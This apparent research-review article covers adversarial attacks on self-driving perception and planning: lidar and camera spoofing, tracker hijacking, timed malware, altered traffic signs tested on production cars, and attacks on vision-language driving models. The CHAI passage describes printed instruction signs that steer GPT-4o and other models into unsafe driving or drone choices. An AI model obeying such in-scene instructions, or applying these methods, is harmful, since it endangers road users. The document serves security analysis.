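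The search started from a computer model of a traffic cone, a bench or a child's toy car, and each step moved points on its surface to make detection less likely. The team knew the internals of the detectors, which came from Apollo and Autoware. They counted an attack as successful only if both the camera and lidar detectors missed the object. Such an attack would work under any rule for combining the two results, since neither detector would report the object.

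In tests that digitally inserted each object 7 metres ahead in 100 recorded street scenes, both detectors missed the altered cones and benches every time and the altered toy cars in at least 91% of scenes. The alterations moved the objects' surfaces by only about 3 centimetres on average. Random dents of a similar size worked in only 8% of scenes, so damage alone doesn't explain the result. Toy cars designed for one pair of detectors also worked against other pairs about 75% of the time, though all the detectors came from the same two open-source systems.

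The physical evidence is more limited. The team tested a full-size 3D-printed object, a 75-centimetre cube, with lidar only. The detector missed it in 107 of 108 frames but found an ordinary cube in 84 of 99. The team lost access to the vehicle before it was ready to test both sensors together, so it used a model road with a small cone. Both detectors missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, while they detected an ordinary one at 19. The positions corresponded to distances of 3 to 3.5 metres on a real road, far too close for a moving car to start braking.

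In a simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit the normal one. Cao and colleagues showed that one object could defeat two sensors, but not that a real car would run into it at speed. The later attack with two small objects also targeted radar and hid a car from a real test vehicle.

### When fusion corrects an error and when one sensor decides

Whether an attacker has to fool every sensor depends on the fusion rule. A rule that protects against phantom objects can make real ones easier to hide. The table compares three simplified rules for a car with a camera and a lidar when an attack affects only the lidar.

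| Fusion rule | The lidar reports a phantom | The lidar misses a real car |
|---|---|---|
| Accept an object if either sensor detects it | The phantom gets through | The camera can still report the car |
| Accept an object only if both detect it | The camera can rule out the phantom | The car disappears |
| Give the lidar priority | The phantom gets through | The car may disappear |

Many systems use neural networks to combine the data before either sensor produces a final list of objects. Such a network can learn to weight the sensors differently in different conditions, but engineers find it harder to predict which sensor's data will prevail when the two conflict. Cao and colleagues note that fixed rules are easier to inspect and to combine with safety measures.

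Fusion works best against a false reading that contradicts something another sensor measures well. If false lidar points form a car on an empty road, the camera shows only asphalt there, so the software can reject the points. Duke University's *WARNING* describes how researchers avoided this conflict by placing false points in front of or behind a real car, in the same direction from the camera. The image still showed a car there, so the two sensors appeared to agree, but the system's estimate of the car's position shifted by several metres.

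The attack works because a camera measures direction much better than distance. The software therefore relies mainly on lidar for distance, even when the camera correctly detects the car. If the estimated distance shifts by a few metres from one moment to the next, a vehicle ahead can also appear to brake or speed up.

Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the attack worked on three lidar-only designs and three that combine lidar with a camera, and that it got past three defences against lidar spoofing. But Sato and colleagues classify the physical version as an attack that must synchronise with the lidar, so randomising the lidar's timing should make it much harder.

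Lidar can also dominate because a rule lets it override other sensors on whether the road is clear. A driving system may keep a map of occupied space alongside its list of objects, and avoid driving into any space marked as occupied. Bouferroum and colleagues note that a mirror phantom can stop a vehicle this way even if the detector labels it "unknown". The rule makes sense for real obstacles, since a car should stop for a fallen tree it can't identify. The 2025 review *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* likewise finds that the effect of some objects that create false lidar detections depends on whether lidar dominates the fusion.

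Having more than one lidar gives a car limited protection. According to Sato and colleagues, lidars that scan the same area can interfere with one another, so each part of the scene is likely to have only one lidar covering it. An attacker who disables that lidar may not need to affect the rest. Where several lidars cover the same area, the attacker could use several lasers, but this would make the attack more expensive and harder to coordinate.

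A different type of sensor does not always provide a working backup. On a clear day, a camera can detect a pedestrian that the lidar has lost, but it may fail in darkness or glare, and an attacker can wait for those conditions. Fog and heavy rain make lidar less reliable too, but they also weaken a laser attack, because the laser has to pass through the same weather.

These experiments used open-source software, research vehicles or individual sensors, and none attacked a commercial robotaxi. Before publishing, Sato and colleagues warned companies that use lidar in Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, and acknowledged that Waymo and others may have their own countermeasures. Those companies' cars may also weight sensor data differently from Apollo or Autoware, so an attack that defeats sensor fusion in one system could fail in another.

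## When a false detection leads to a crash and when it does not

An error that gets past sensor fusion must also get through tracking, prediction and planning before it changes how the car drives. Each step filters out some errors and magnifies others. An attack can therefore fool a detector in most frames without affecting how the car drives, while another that lasts only a few frames can cause a crash.

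### What an error needs at each step

*How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers and draws graphs of how each attack's error travels from the sensor to the brakes. Three properties largely determine whether the error reaches the brakes. Precision is how closely the attacker controls the error, such as exactly where a false vehicle appears. Continuity is how reliably the error recurs from frame to frame, and the review rates it as high only if the attack succeeds in at least 90% of frames. The third property is the distance from the car to where the error takes effect.

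| Step | What the error needs | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion | It outweighs the data from the other sensors | Another sensor detects the real object, or the empty road |
| Tracking | It recurs over several frames | The tracker ignores brief detections and bridges brief gaps |
| Prediction | It recurs in nearly every frame and moves plausibly | The software smooths the movement, or makes no prediction for slow objects |
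| Planning | It affects the car's path, close enough to matter now | The car is going elsewhere, or has time to correct the mistake |

A tracker can keep reporting an object through frames in which the detector misses it, which can help or hinder an attacker. The tracker may continuously report a false vehicle that appears in only 70% of frames, but a hiding attack that works in 70% of frames may achieve nothing because the tracker keeps reporting the real object.

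Almost every attack is hardest to carry out close to the car, where an error has to occur to cause hard braking or a collision. Close objects are the hardest to fake or hide because they fill more of the camera image and return more lidar points. Zhang and colleagues cite one attack that hid objects from some lidars at 5 metres but became less effective as the objects got closer.

Some errors also matter only in particular scenes. Failing to detect a stop sign leads to a collision only if something is crossing, while a missed vehicle directly ahead can be enough to cause one.

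The graphs show which routes are possible, not how often an attack would succeed. Two experts drew each one by hand and settled their differences by discussion. Fifteen security researchers then checked graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six measures, but only 53% approved of how the graphs handled uncertainty. There is also little evidence on sensor fusion, because researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation (working out the vehicle's own position) against a system that combines sensors.

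### A false vehicle too far away to brake for

Zhang and colleagues consider a lidar attack that adds a false vehicle. Placing the false vehicle directly in front of a car can make the car brake hard, but current spoofing equipment struggles to create one within 5 metres of a modern lidar. A false vehicle farther away is easier to create but may not require an immediate response. The attacker can get around this by making the false vehicle move.

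Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres a second, and its lidar falsely detects a vehicle in a side road 28 metres ahead. The false vehicle appears to be 4 metres from the car's path and moving towards it at 2 metres a second. The prediction software calculates that it will be in the lane in two seconds, just as the car arrives, so the planner brakes now. A planner that considered only current positions would carry on, because the lane is still clear.

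The attacker has to control the false vehicle's position precisely from one scan to the next, because the software works out speed from changes in position. If the lidar scans ten times a second, an accidental shift of 20 centimetres between two scans looks like a speed of 2 metres a second. Trackers average over several scans, which removes some of this error, but the false vehicle still has to move smoothly for long enough to produce a prediction. In an earlier study of prediction attacks that the review cites, keeping up an error for six frames was much harder than causing one in a single frame.

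Real driving software adds further obstacles. Baidu's Apollo smooths an object's movement before predicting its path, and may make no prediction if the object is too slow, as the creeping vehicle in this example might be. Earlier researchers also attacked a neural network that Apollo uses only for close objects on roads without clear lane markings. In one earlier attack, objects placed around a parked car made a test system brake as if the car were about to move. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo wouldn't predict any movement for a stationary car, so the attack would probably fail there.

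They also found a case where tracking made a small error much worse. Using recorded driving data, they switched the label on a nearby car back and forth between "car" and "motorcycle". The detector still reported something in the right place, but the tracker treated the two labels as different objects. After half a second it had discarded the car's track, and the new one was too short for the software to predict any movement. The team inserted the wrong labels directly, so the test shows a weakness in the software but doesn't show that a roadside attack would work.

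### Altered signs that a whole system still stopped for

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether patterns that hide a stop sign from a detector would make a car drive past the sign without stopping. They printed five full-size signs using patterns from three published attacks. Together, the signs were designed to fool four detectors. They filmed each sign at the roadside from distances of 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often the detector found it in each of nine distance bands.

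They then used these results in a driving simulator. As the simulated car approached a stop sign, a program deleted detections at random, at the rate measured for that distance. The rest of the system was a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo, and speed control from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They ran each attack ten times at each of three speeds, 25, 30 and 35 mph. The car never crossed the stop line, even though the most successful pattern had a 71.2% success rate against its detector.

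The attacks failed because they worked at the wrong distances. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. The attacked detector still found one of the signs in 90.4% of frames at distances of 15 to 20 metres, so the tracker had registered the sign before the car reached the last point where it could stop.

The 71.2% figure also greatly overstates the pattern's effect. It is the average rate at which the detector YOLO v2 missed the altered sign across all nine distance bands. YOLO v2 never detected an ordinary sign more than 20 metres away, and its average miss rate for that sign, calculated in the same way, was about 66%. The pattern therefore added only about five percentage points. Between 10 and 15 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

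The simulation may have been slightly too easy for the tracker, because deleting detections at random scatters the misses, while a real pattern may hide a sign for many frames in a row. Little can be learned from the test of the fourth detector, Faster R-CNN, either, because the pattern's success rate against it was only 5.2%, perhaps because the pattern was designed to attack a different version of the detector.

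The earlier searches were based on a mix of sign sizes that didn't match a real approach, and they left out the car's braking distance and the software that follows the detector. When Wang and colleagues accounted for all three, the share of runs in which the car crossed the line rose by around 70 percentage points. The earlier patterns therefore failed because they were badly designed for the task, so their failure doesn't show that tracking makes a car safe from altered signs.

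### Why it was easier to stop a car than to steer it

Other parts of a driving system besides tracking can also block an attack. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three complete driving programs from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition held in a driving simulator. Each program used a learned model to turn camera images into a planned path or driving commands. The team knew the models' internals but left the programs unchanged, and placed printed-style patterns on the simulated road.

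Patterns designed to stop the car worked against all three programs, and the car never completed its route. The team repeated the test three times with one program, TCP, and got the same result each time. Neither a patch of random noise nor a pattern designed without allowing for changes in colour and lighting stopped the car. However, the researchers had turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patterns, so the test left out one of the main difficulties of a real road.

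Patterns designed to steer the car were far less successful. They were meant to send it into the oncoming lane on a straight road, or to make it go straight on at a right turn. The patterns changed the direction chosen by the learned models in TCP and a second program, NEAT, but the car stayed on course with both programs. Each has a rule that compares the planned path with the next point on the GPS route. If the two differ too much, the car steers towards the GPS point instead.

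To check this explanation, Wong and colleagues replaced the model's output with a constant left turn command, but the cars stayed in their lanes. When they switched off TCP's rule, the steering attack succeeded. The attack still failed against NEAT without its rule, probably because of NEAT's controller, the software that converts the planned path into steering commands. The team calculated that TCP's GPS rule alone made steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

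The difference probably arises because a GPS route shows roughly where the car should be heading, but not whether the road ahead is clear. The car can therefore use the route to detect a false turn, but not a needless stop. Such a stop is usually less dangerous than a swerve into oncoming traffic.

The results are good evidence that fooling the model is not enough to control the car. But none of the three programs used lidar, and the team tested only two locations, so the results don't establish how often attacks on other systems would fail.

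### Moving an object instead of hiding it

An attack must be very reliable to hide an object long enough for a tracker to drop it. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attack on the detector alone needs at least a 98% success rate over 60 consecutive frames to have a significant effect. If success in each frame is independent, an attack with a 98% chance of hiding the object per frame has about a 30% chance of hiding it in all 60, compared with only 0.2% for an attack with a 90% chance per frame.

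ControlLoc avoids this requirement by turning the tracker's memory against it. A tracker decides whether a new detection belongs to an object it already knows by comparing their boxes in the image. The usual measure is the area the boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways by a fraction s of its width, then:

overlap = (1 − s) / (1 + s)

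Shifting a detection box sideways by a quarter of its width leaves an overlap of 0.6 with its original position. If the overlap is above the tracker's threshold, the tracker matches the shifted box to the same car and estimates that the car is moving sideways. If the shift is large enough to bring the overlap below the threshold, the tracker starts a new track instead.

The attack makes the detector report a shifted box and then briefly hides the real car. With no new detections to correct it, the tracker continues the false sideways movement. If it has inferred a speed of 3 metres a second and keeps the track for one second, it will place the car 3 metres from its true position, nearly a full lane away. When the detector finds the real car again, the new box does not overlap the track, so the tracker treats the car as a new object and waits several more frames before reporting it.

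Depending on the direction of the shift, a car directly ahead can appear to leave the lane, so that the car behind drives into it, or a parked car can appear to pull out, causing an emergency stop. A printed pattern can't change between frames, so the team used a video screen on the back of the target car. They designed the patterns with full knowledge of the detector, but all they needed to know about the tracker was its matching conditions.

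The paper's four main percentages measure different things:

| Result | What the team tested | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|
| 98.1% | Recorded street scenes with the pattern added digitally, using four detectors and four trackers | At the end of the attack, the real car's box matched no existing track |
| 79% | 360 videos of a real car with the screen, filmed from a moving vehicle and processed with Apollo's detector and tracker | The same mismatch |
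| 72.5% | Apollo driving a simulated car, with the false track movement inserted into its software | A collision |
| 96.3% | The same simulation, with a parked car appearing to pull out | An unnecessary emergency stop |

The first result is an average over trials, not frames. Successful attacks needed 2.8 frames on average, which explains how they could get past trackers that defeat an unreliable hiding attack. In the real-vehicle videos, the success rate was 87% under cloud, 77% in sunshine and 73% at night. An older attack of the same type never succeeded in those tests. No car drove itself in any of the videos, so the 79% success rate doesn't measure crashes or dangerous manoeuvres.

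The simulation figures need more caution. The paper's abstract reports 72.5% for collisions and 96.3% for unnecessary stops, but its detailed results give 72.1% and 82.9%. Ma and colleagues based the simulated false movements on their real-vehicle tests. If they used only movements from successful attacks, the collision rate leaves out attempts that failed before reaching the planner. In the videos, attacks that made a car appear to leave the lane succeeded 70.5% of the time. In that case, the overall collision rate would be about 51% (70.5% × 72.1%), assuming the same conditions in both tests.

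Speed also affected the outcome. At 10 km/h, the false movement often ended before the car reached the vehicle ahead, so the tracker had time to recover. At high speed, the car could pass a parked vehicle before the false track had moved far enough to trigger braking.

In tests of Apollo with several sensors, the attack still succeeded 76.8% of the time when the camera was the main sensor. Lidar could often correct the error when it was the main sensor. The tests didn't include any commercial driving system, so the result matters most for cars that rely on cameras and use a similar tracker.

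### The same errors at a better moment

Even a successful attack on the tracker may do no harm if the road is empty or the car has plenty of room to stop. Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020) measured how much an attacker gains by choosing the moment in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*. Their malware alters the camera feed inside the car, so it isn't a physical-world attack, but it let them compare similar perception errors introduced at random and at chosen times.

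The malware watched a safety margin:

margin = distance the car can travel without hitting anything − distance it needs to stop comfortably

A small neural network predicted how far this margin would shrink if an attack started immediately and lasted a given number of frames. The malware attacked only once the predicted margin was small enough, making a vehicle or pedestrian appear to move away, move into the lane or disappear. The team tested the malware in simulation on Apollo, with two cameras and a lidar.

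| | Everything random | Suitable target, random time and duration | Suitable target, chosen time and duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 3 of 131 runs (2.3%) | 230 of 851 (27.0%) | 640 of 851 (75.2%) |
| Crashes | 0 of 131 runs | 29 of 568 (5.1%) | 299 of 568 (52.6%) |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison, because the fully random attacks took place in a different traffic scene. Choosing when to attack and for how long made crashes about ten times as common. The largest increase, from 3.5% of runs to 84.1%, came when the attack made a pedestrian crossing the road appear to move out of the car's way. The simulator couldn't continue at very short distances, so Jha and colleagues counted a crash whenever the margin fell below 4 metres. Some of these crashes might therefore have been near misses.

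The lidar gave pedestrians less protection than vehicles because it detected them later. The malware typically had to alter only 14 frames, or about a second of video, to hide a pedestrian, compared with 48 frames to hide a vehicle. A second sensor is of limited use if it detects the object only after the car should have started braking.

The malware also kept its errors within the detector's normal range. It capped how long an object stayed hidden at about the 99th percentile of the detector's natural gaps, and it kept position shifts within one standard deviation of normal. A monitor designed to detect unusually large errors might not have flagged them. The errors were dangerous because the malware combined them when the car had little room left.

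As with the tampered stop sign, the attacker gains by choosing the failure instead of leaving it to chance. A car usually has room to recover from a one-second gap in detection, but not if a pedestrian steps into the road during that gap. An attacker at the roadside can't watch through the car's cameras as the malware did, but can control part of the timing by choosing the location, because cars tend to approach a given junction at similar speeds and start braking in similar places.

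The search for planner failures by Sadeghi and colleagues supports this point but also shows its limits. The errors it found clustered around the moments when the car was close to another vehicle, and vehicles not involved in the collision usually appeared in the right place. In some cases, the errors shifted a vehicle's position step by step and the tracker followed, much as in ControlLoc. One missed detection was enough to cause a crash in a left turn across traffic. When the car was following another vehicle, the search found no crash with fewer than 63 missed detections out of 473.

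These error sequences looked ordinary under the team's statistical model of the detector's mistakes, and most ranked between the 95th and 99th percentiles for likelihood compared with real detector output. But they were isolated, in that small random changes to them usually removed the crash. The chance of a crash depends on how many sequences cause one as well as on how typical each is. A particular combination of hundreds of small position errors will almost never occur by chance, even if every error in it is typical.

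That isolation also protects a car from attackers, who rarely have control to within a few centimetres when using a printed pattern or a laser. Cruder errors are more worrying. Losing a vehicle completely, which was the starting point of each search, caused a collision without any fine tuning. ControlLoc's false movement also tolerates some variation, since it worked with four trackers even though the team designed the patterns only against the detectors.

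## Tests of sign attacks on production cars

To find out whether a printed pattern fools a particular production car, outside researchers have to drive that car past it, and few have done so. Their tests cover traffic sign recognition, a driver-assistance function that detects signs with a camera and typically shows them on the dashboard.

### Early tests on one car each

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) say in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* that they were the first to test such an attack on a production car. They drove past printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h, and about 40% of the signs fooled the car. They had screened the signs beforehand and tested only the promising ones, so an attacker's first attempt would probably be less likely to succeed.

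*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) compared four kinds of attack: hiding a sign, creating a false one, making the detector misread a sign as anything else, and making it misread a sign as one particular other sign. In driving tests against YOLO v5, three of the four succeeded more than 90% of the time. On a brand-new car, the paper reports success for only two, hiding a sign and making the car misread it as anything else. The researchers' explanation is that these two only have to destroy the features a detector looks for, while the other two have to imitate the features of a different sign. Imitated features are harder to print and photograph accurately. Imitation also depends more on the details of the target model, and the researchers didn't even know what type of network the car used.

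Each of these tests used one car, so neither could show whether that car was typical.

### Four cars and thirty combinations

The largest test is *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which Wang and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025. They tried three published hiding attacks on four recent car models, using a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. They had no access to the models inside the cars, so they computed the attack patterns on two substitute models. They tested 30 of the 48 possible combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute, driving each combination three times at 5 mph.

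Two combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in all three. The attacks therefore succeeded in 6 of 90 drives past a sign, or 6.67%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when the patterns were tested on models they were not designed to attack. The gap is very large, although the figures are not quite comparable because most earlier work tested research models without the rest of a car's software.

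Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign recognition. None of the attacks worked on the other three cars. The hiding attack that had worked on a new car in 2022 failed on all four when Wang's team tried to reproduce it.

With only three runs per combination, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 63% (at 95% confidence), so some of the 28 failed combinations may work occasionally. They can't all do so, though, because 84 failures in 84 runs imply an average success rate below about 3.5% for those combinations. The average for the combinations that produced the six successful runs is less certain and could be as low as 61%.

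The team also tested in only one lighting condition, and the low speed may have affected the results. A car doing 5 mph takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres to a sign, compared with about two seconds at 50 km/h. Its camera records roughly six times as many frames over that distance, and each frame is another chance to detect the sign. Some of the patterns that failed at 5 mph might therefore have worked at normal speed. But faster driving also adds motion blur, which could obscure the details of a printed pattern.

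### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars, once they had recognised a sign, kept it in memory until they drove past its position, even if they could no longer detect it. This memory depends on the car's position, whereas a tracker's short memory depends on time. A pattern that starts hiding the sign halfway through the approach is therefore too late, because the car has already stored the sign.

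This makes hiding a sign much harder than creating a false one. Suppose that a car has n separate opportunities to recognise a sign on its approach, each long enough for the software to register it, and that an attack succeeds at each with probability p. If the opportunities are independent:

chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The hiding attack has to succeed every time, and the appearing attack only once. With ten opportunities, the results are:

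| Success at each opportunity | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.00001% | 89% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |

An attacker would need a 99% success rate at each opportunity to hide a sign on nine approaches out of ten, but about 21% to create a false sign equally often.

One view of a sign closely resembles the next, so real opportunities are not independent. A pattern that works at 20 metres will probably also work at 19. This raises the success rate of hiding attacks and lowers that of appearing attacks. If all ten opportunities succeed or fail together, both kinds of attack succeed at the rate p. An attack with a 50% chance at each opportunity would hide a sign on between 0.1% and 50% of approaches, depending on how strongly the opportunities are linked. Between full independence and full dependence,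 appearing attacks still succeed more often than hiding attacks, but the gap is smaller than in the table.

Many older papers reported the share of frames in which a detector missed a sign. An attack can score high on this measure and still fail, because a few detections are enough for the car to remember the sign. Wang's team designed new measures that account for this memory and calculate success for the whole recognition system. When they re-scored existing hiding attacks this way, success rates fell, and some of the new results contradicted claims in the original papers. For example, if the 51.6% average were the chance of hiding the sign at each of ten independent opportunities to detect it, the sign would stay hidden on only 0.13% of approaches.

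Sign memory can't fully explain why nearly all of the attacks failed, because the one car without it also resisted every attack. Most likely, the patterns didn't transfer to that car's detector. The car whose stop-sign recognition failed did have sign memory, so in all six successful runs the pattern must have kept it from registering the sign at any point in the approach. That is a much stronger result than a high miss rate per frame.

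### A false sign on two more cars

If sign memory favours appearing attacks, they should do better on production cars than hiding attacks did. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the only later test that bears directly on this. Wang is an author of both studies. The attack, DiffSign, uses an image generator to produce posters that look to people like street art or a logo but that a detector recognises as a traffic sign. DiffSign replaces the features people rely on most, such as the word "STOP", with something else, such as a ghost, and adjusts the picture until the detector recognises a sign.

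The method exploits the fact that people rely on a stop sign's lettering more than detectors do. In one experiment, the team generated stop signs with a single feature missing. Without the lettering, only 19% of human judgements identified a stop sign, while the detector still recognised one in 82% of images. The detector's rate was lower without the shape (62%) or the colour (69%). A driver notices at once that a red octagon with a ghost on it is odd, but a detector that depends mostly on shape and colour can still identify it as a stop sign.

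Ma and colleagues then drove two production cars from leading brands past printed posters on a sunny afternoon, with the poster either straight ahead or off to the side. Each car passed the poster ten times in each scenario. Between runs, the team drove away from the site to clear the sign from the car's memory, as Wang's earlier study had recommended. A researcher in the back seat watched the displays, which showed a false 5 km/h limit or a false "children crossing" sign on 97% of passes.

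That result contrasts sharply with 6.67%, but sign memory is only one possible reason. DiffSign is also newer and works better on detectors it wasn't built on. In digital tests, an older "appearing" attack fooled the detector it was built on 98.6% of the time but most others less than 7% of the time. DiffSign averaged 82.7% over eight detectors and did slightly better on several of the others than on the one it was built on. Its pictures keep some of the broad features that many detectors use, while the older attack relied on fine detail that only one model responded to.

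Night-time results show how a car's memory of detected signs could make up for an attack that often fails in individual frames. After dark, the false stop sign fooled a research detector in 47.8% of frames, compared with 85.4% in sunshine. If a car had ten independent chances to detect the sign, each with a 47.8% chance of success, and needed only one detection, it would register the sign on 99.8% of approaches. Ma and colleagues make the same point, although they tested the production cars only in daylight.

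The 97% result has several limitations. The team tested only two cars and two types of sign, and one of the cars doesn't recognise stop signs at all. They don't describe any runs past an untuned poster, and a car that reacts to a stop sign on a billboard might also react to any round picture with a red rim. The posters were also imperfectly disguised. Of 121 people who judged images of signs and attacks, 21% thought DiffSign's pictures contained a real sign, and only 41% thought they were likely to see such pictures in daily life.

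The test also recorded only what the cars displayed, not whether either car would have slowed down for the false limit. A driver who saw "5" appear on a fast road would probably ignore it. The evidence for an effect on driving comes from a simulator, where a car stopped for DiffSign's false stop sign in all ten runs and never stopped for three older versions. DiffSign succeeded because it worked from as far as 30 metres, while one older pattern worked only from about 15 metres, too late to influence the planner.

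### Certain on one model, absent on others

In Wang's test, two patterns always worked against one car's stop-sign recognition, and nothing worked in any other case. The average success rate of 6.67% therefore doesn't describe any of the cars. A driver who wants to know whether an altered stop sign is dangerous needs the figure for their own car model, because an average over several models may greatly overstate or understate the risk.

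This changes the earlier example of the tampered junction, which gave every car the same one-in-two chance of missing the sign. In mixed traffic, if 500 cars pass a day and 5% of them are a vulnerable car model, the sign would cause about 25 misses, all by that model. If all 500 passes were by a robotaxi fleet with one car model and one software version, the sign might cause 500 misses or none.

An attacker with access to one of the vulnerable cars could also beat the average success rate by trying several patterns, discarding the failures before anyone else encountered them, and keeping whichever worked. Wang's results suggest that a pattern that works once may keep working, though on three of the four cars no pattern in the set was worth keeping. The 28 failed combinations are therefore better evidence about an attacker who uses a published pattern without testing it than about one who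 can test it first.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no later published test on the scale of Wang's. Several recent projects involve real cars or printed signs but don't report testing sign attacks on production cars. Lyu and colleagues camouflaged an Audi to hide it from detection, but did not test the Audi's own perception. *Beyond Crash* used a small model car with a phone screen mounted on the vehicle ahead of it. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, researchers tried an attack called AdvWT, which disguises its changes to a sign as ordinary wear, on eight recognition models and on printed signs. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a test platform that supports five commercial vehicles, including models from Tesla, Xiaomi and XPeng, and can record each time a human driver takes over. The paper reports no attack results for these vehicles.

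The public evidence on robotaxis is even weaker. Jason Carr's videos with the stop-sign shirt are the closest thing to a test, and they had no controls. Operators may well have run better tests on their own vehicles, but until one of them publishes the results, outsiders can't tell whether a given fleet resembles the one car that missed the altered stop sign every time or the three that never missed it.

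## Attacks on driving systems built as one network or on language models

Some newer driving systems use a single network to turn camera images directly into a planned path, with no separate function for recognising signs. Others use a vision-language model, a language model that accepts images as well as text, to describe the scene and decide what to do. An attacker only has to make these systems choose the wrong action, which doesn't require hiding an object from a detector.

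### Which checks the newer designs remove and keep

In the traditional chain, the software can check each planned path against the list of detected objects. A single network replaces that list with thousands of internal numbers, which may hold the same information, but no simple rule can look up "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead" in them. Some end-to-end systems keep specialised modules, which give engineers more to inspect. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) tested almost invisible changes to the camera image on systems with and without such modules, and both kinds drove substantially worse.

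These systems can still check the network's output. Many of the networks output a series of points for the car to drive through, and ordinary control software converts the points into steering and braking. That software can limit how sharply the car steers, or compare the path with the GPS route, as the driving program TCP does.

A vision-language model describes the scene in words before choosing an action. In DriveLM, a research system, the model answers questions about what is ahead and whether there is a pedestrian before it answers what the car should do. Another system, LeapVAD, first lists "critical objects" such as pedestrians and traffic lights. Engineers can read these answers, and a program could reject "accelerate" whenever the description puts a pedestrian in the road, but this only helps if the description is correct.

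It is hard for outsiders to tell what software a particular car runs. Tesla has described FSD as an end-to-end network since version 12 in 2024, but outsiders can't tell from that description which checks surround the network. Manufacturers typically don't disclose which vision-language model a vehicle uses, as Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues note in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026). In *Off the Rails* (2026), Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues write that commercial systems already include the kind of path planner they attacked, and they name Waymo's MotionDiffuser and Nvidia's Cosmos as examples. But companies publish many models that are never used to drive a car, so these examples don't establish what software steers a Waymo robotaxi.

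### Instructions written in the scene

A driving model has to obey some of the text it sees, such as a board that a road worker holds up. An attacker can exploit this by putting up their own instruction. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) searched for signs that a model would reliably obey. A language model proposed short commands and used the target model's answers to find which ones worked. A second search then chose the wording and colours together to find one sign that worked across several images. The attacker had to be able to query the target model and know its standing instructions, but needed no access to its internals.

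The team tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and an open model, InternVL2.5, on one driving task and two drone tasks. The table shows the share of images for which the model chose the attacker's answer, counting only images not used in the search.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a driving action (DriveLM) | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
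| Choose a safe roof for a drone to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Find a particular police car from a drone | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

InternVL2.5 chose the attacker's driving action in a third of images even without a sign, so adding the sign raised that rate by only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes without a sign but followed the signs more often. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher rate of following signs in new images to its better text recognition.

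The drone landing was the only task they tested in a simulator where the model's decisions controlled the flight. Without a sign, the drone always chose the safe roof, but a sign on the hazardous roof diverted it there in 92% of runs. For driving, they used a small robot car with another robot parked in front of it, so the right decision was to stop. GPT-4o decided to proceed in 4.3% of photographs without a sign, 87.8% with a printed sign on the robot ahead, and 92.5% with the sign off to the side. The corresponding figures for InternVL2.5 were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%.

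These percentages count decisions on photographs from the robot's camera, not drives that ended in a collision. The comparison photographs had no sign, rather than a sign with neutral words. Both models were general-purpose, with no special training for driving, and were old by late 2026.

The words on the sign mattered more than its appearance, although both contributed. In attacks meant to make GPT-4o proceed, a randomly chosen command in tuned colours worked 58% of the time, commands from the list in plain colours 66%, and the full search 84%. *QuISE* (2026) similarly found, using 600 attacked images from outside this experiment, that replacing or garbling the inserted words weakened the attacks more than blurring, rotating or shrinking them.

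Newer models could be either more or less vulnerable. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026) found that the success of attacks through text in images depends on whether the model can read the text and whether it refuses to comply. Better reading helps the attacker unless the model also gets better at judging which text to obey. The balance between these abilities seems to differ between models, since *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) reports substantial variation in vulnerability.

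### Patterns that change the description or the decision

Patterns without words can also mislead these models. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested three open driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA simulator. In one scene, a car travelling at 30 km/h approached a pedestrian on a crossing, and the researchers placed a pattern on a bus shelter's advertising panel to try to make the models recommend accelerating. In the other, the car drove at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and they placed a pattern on a billboard to try to make the models recommend turning right into the barrier.

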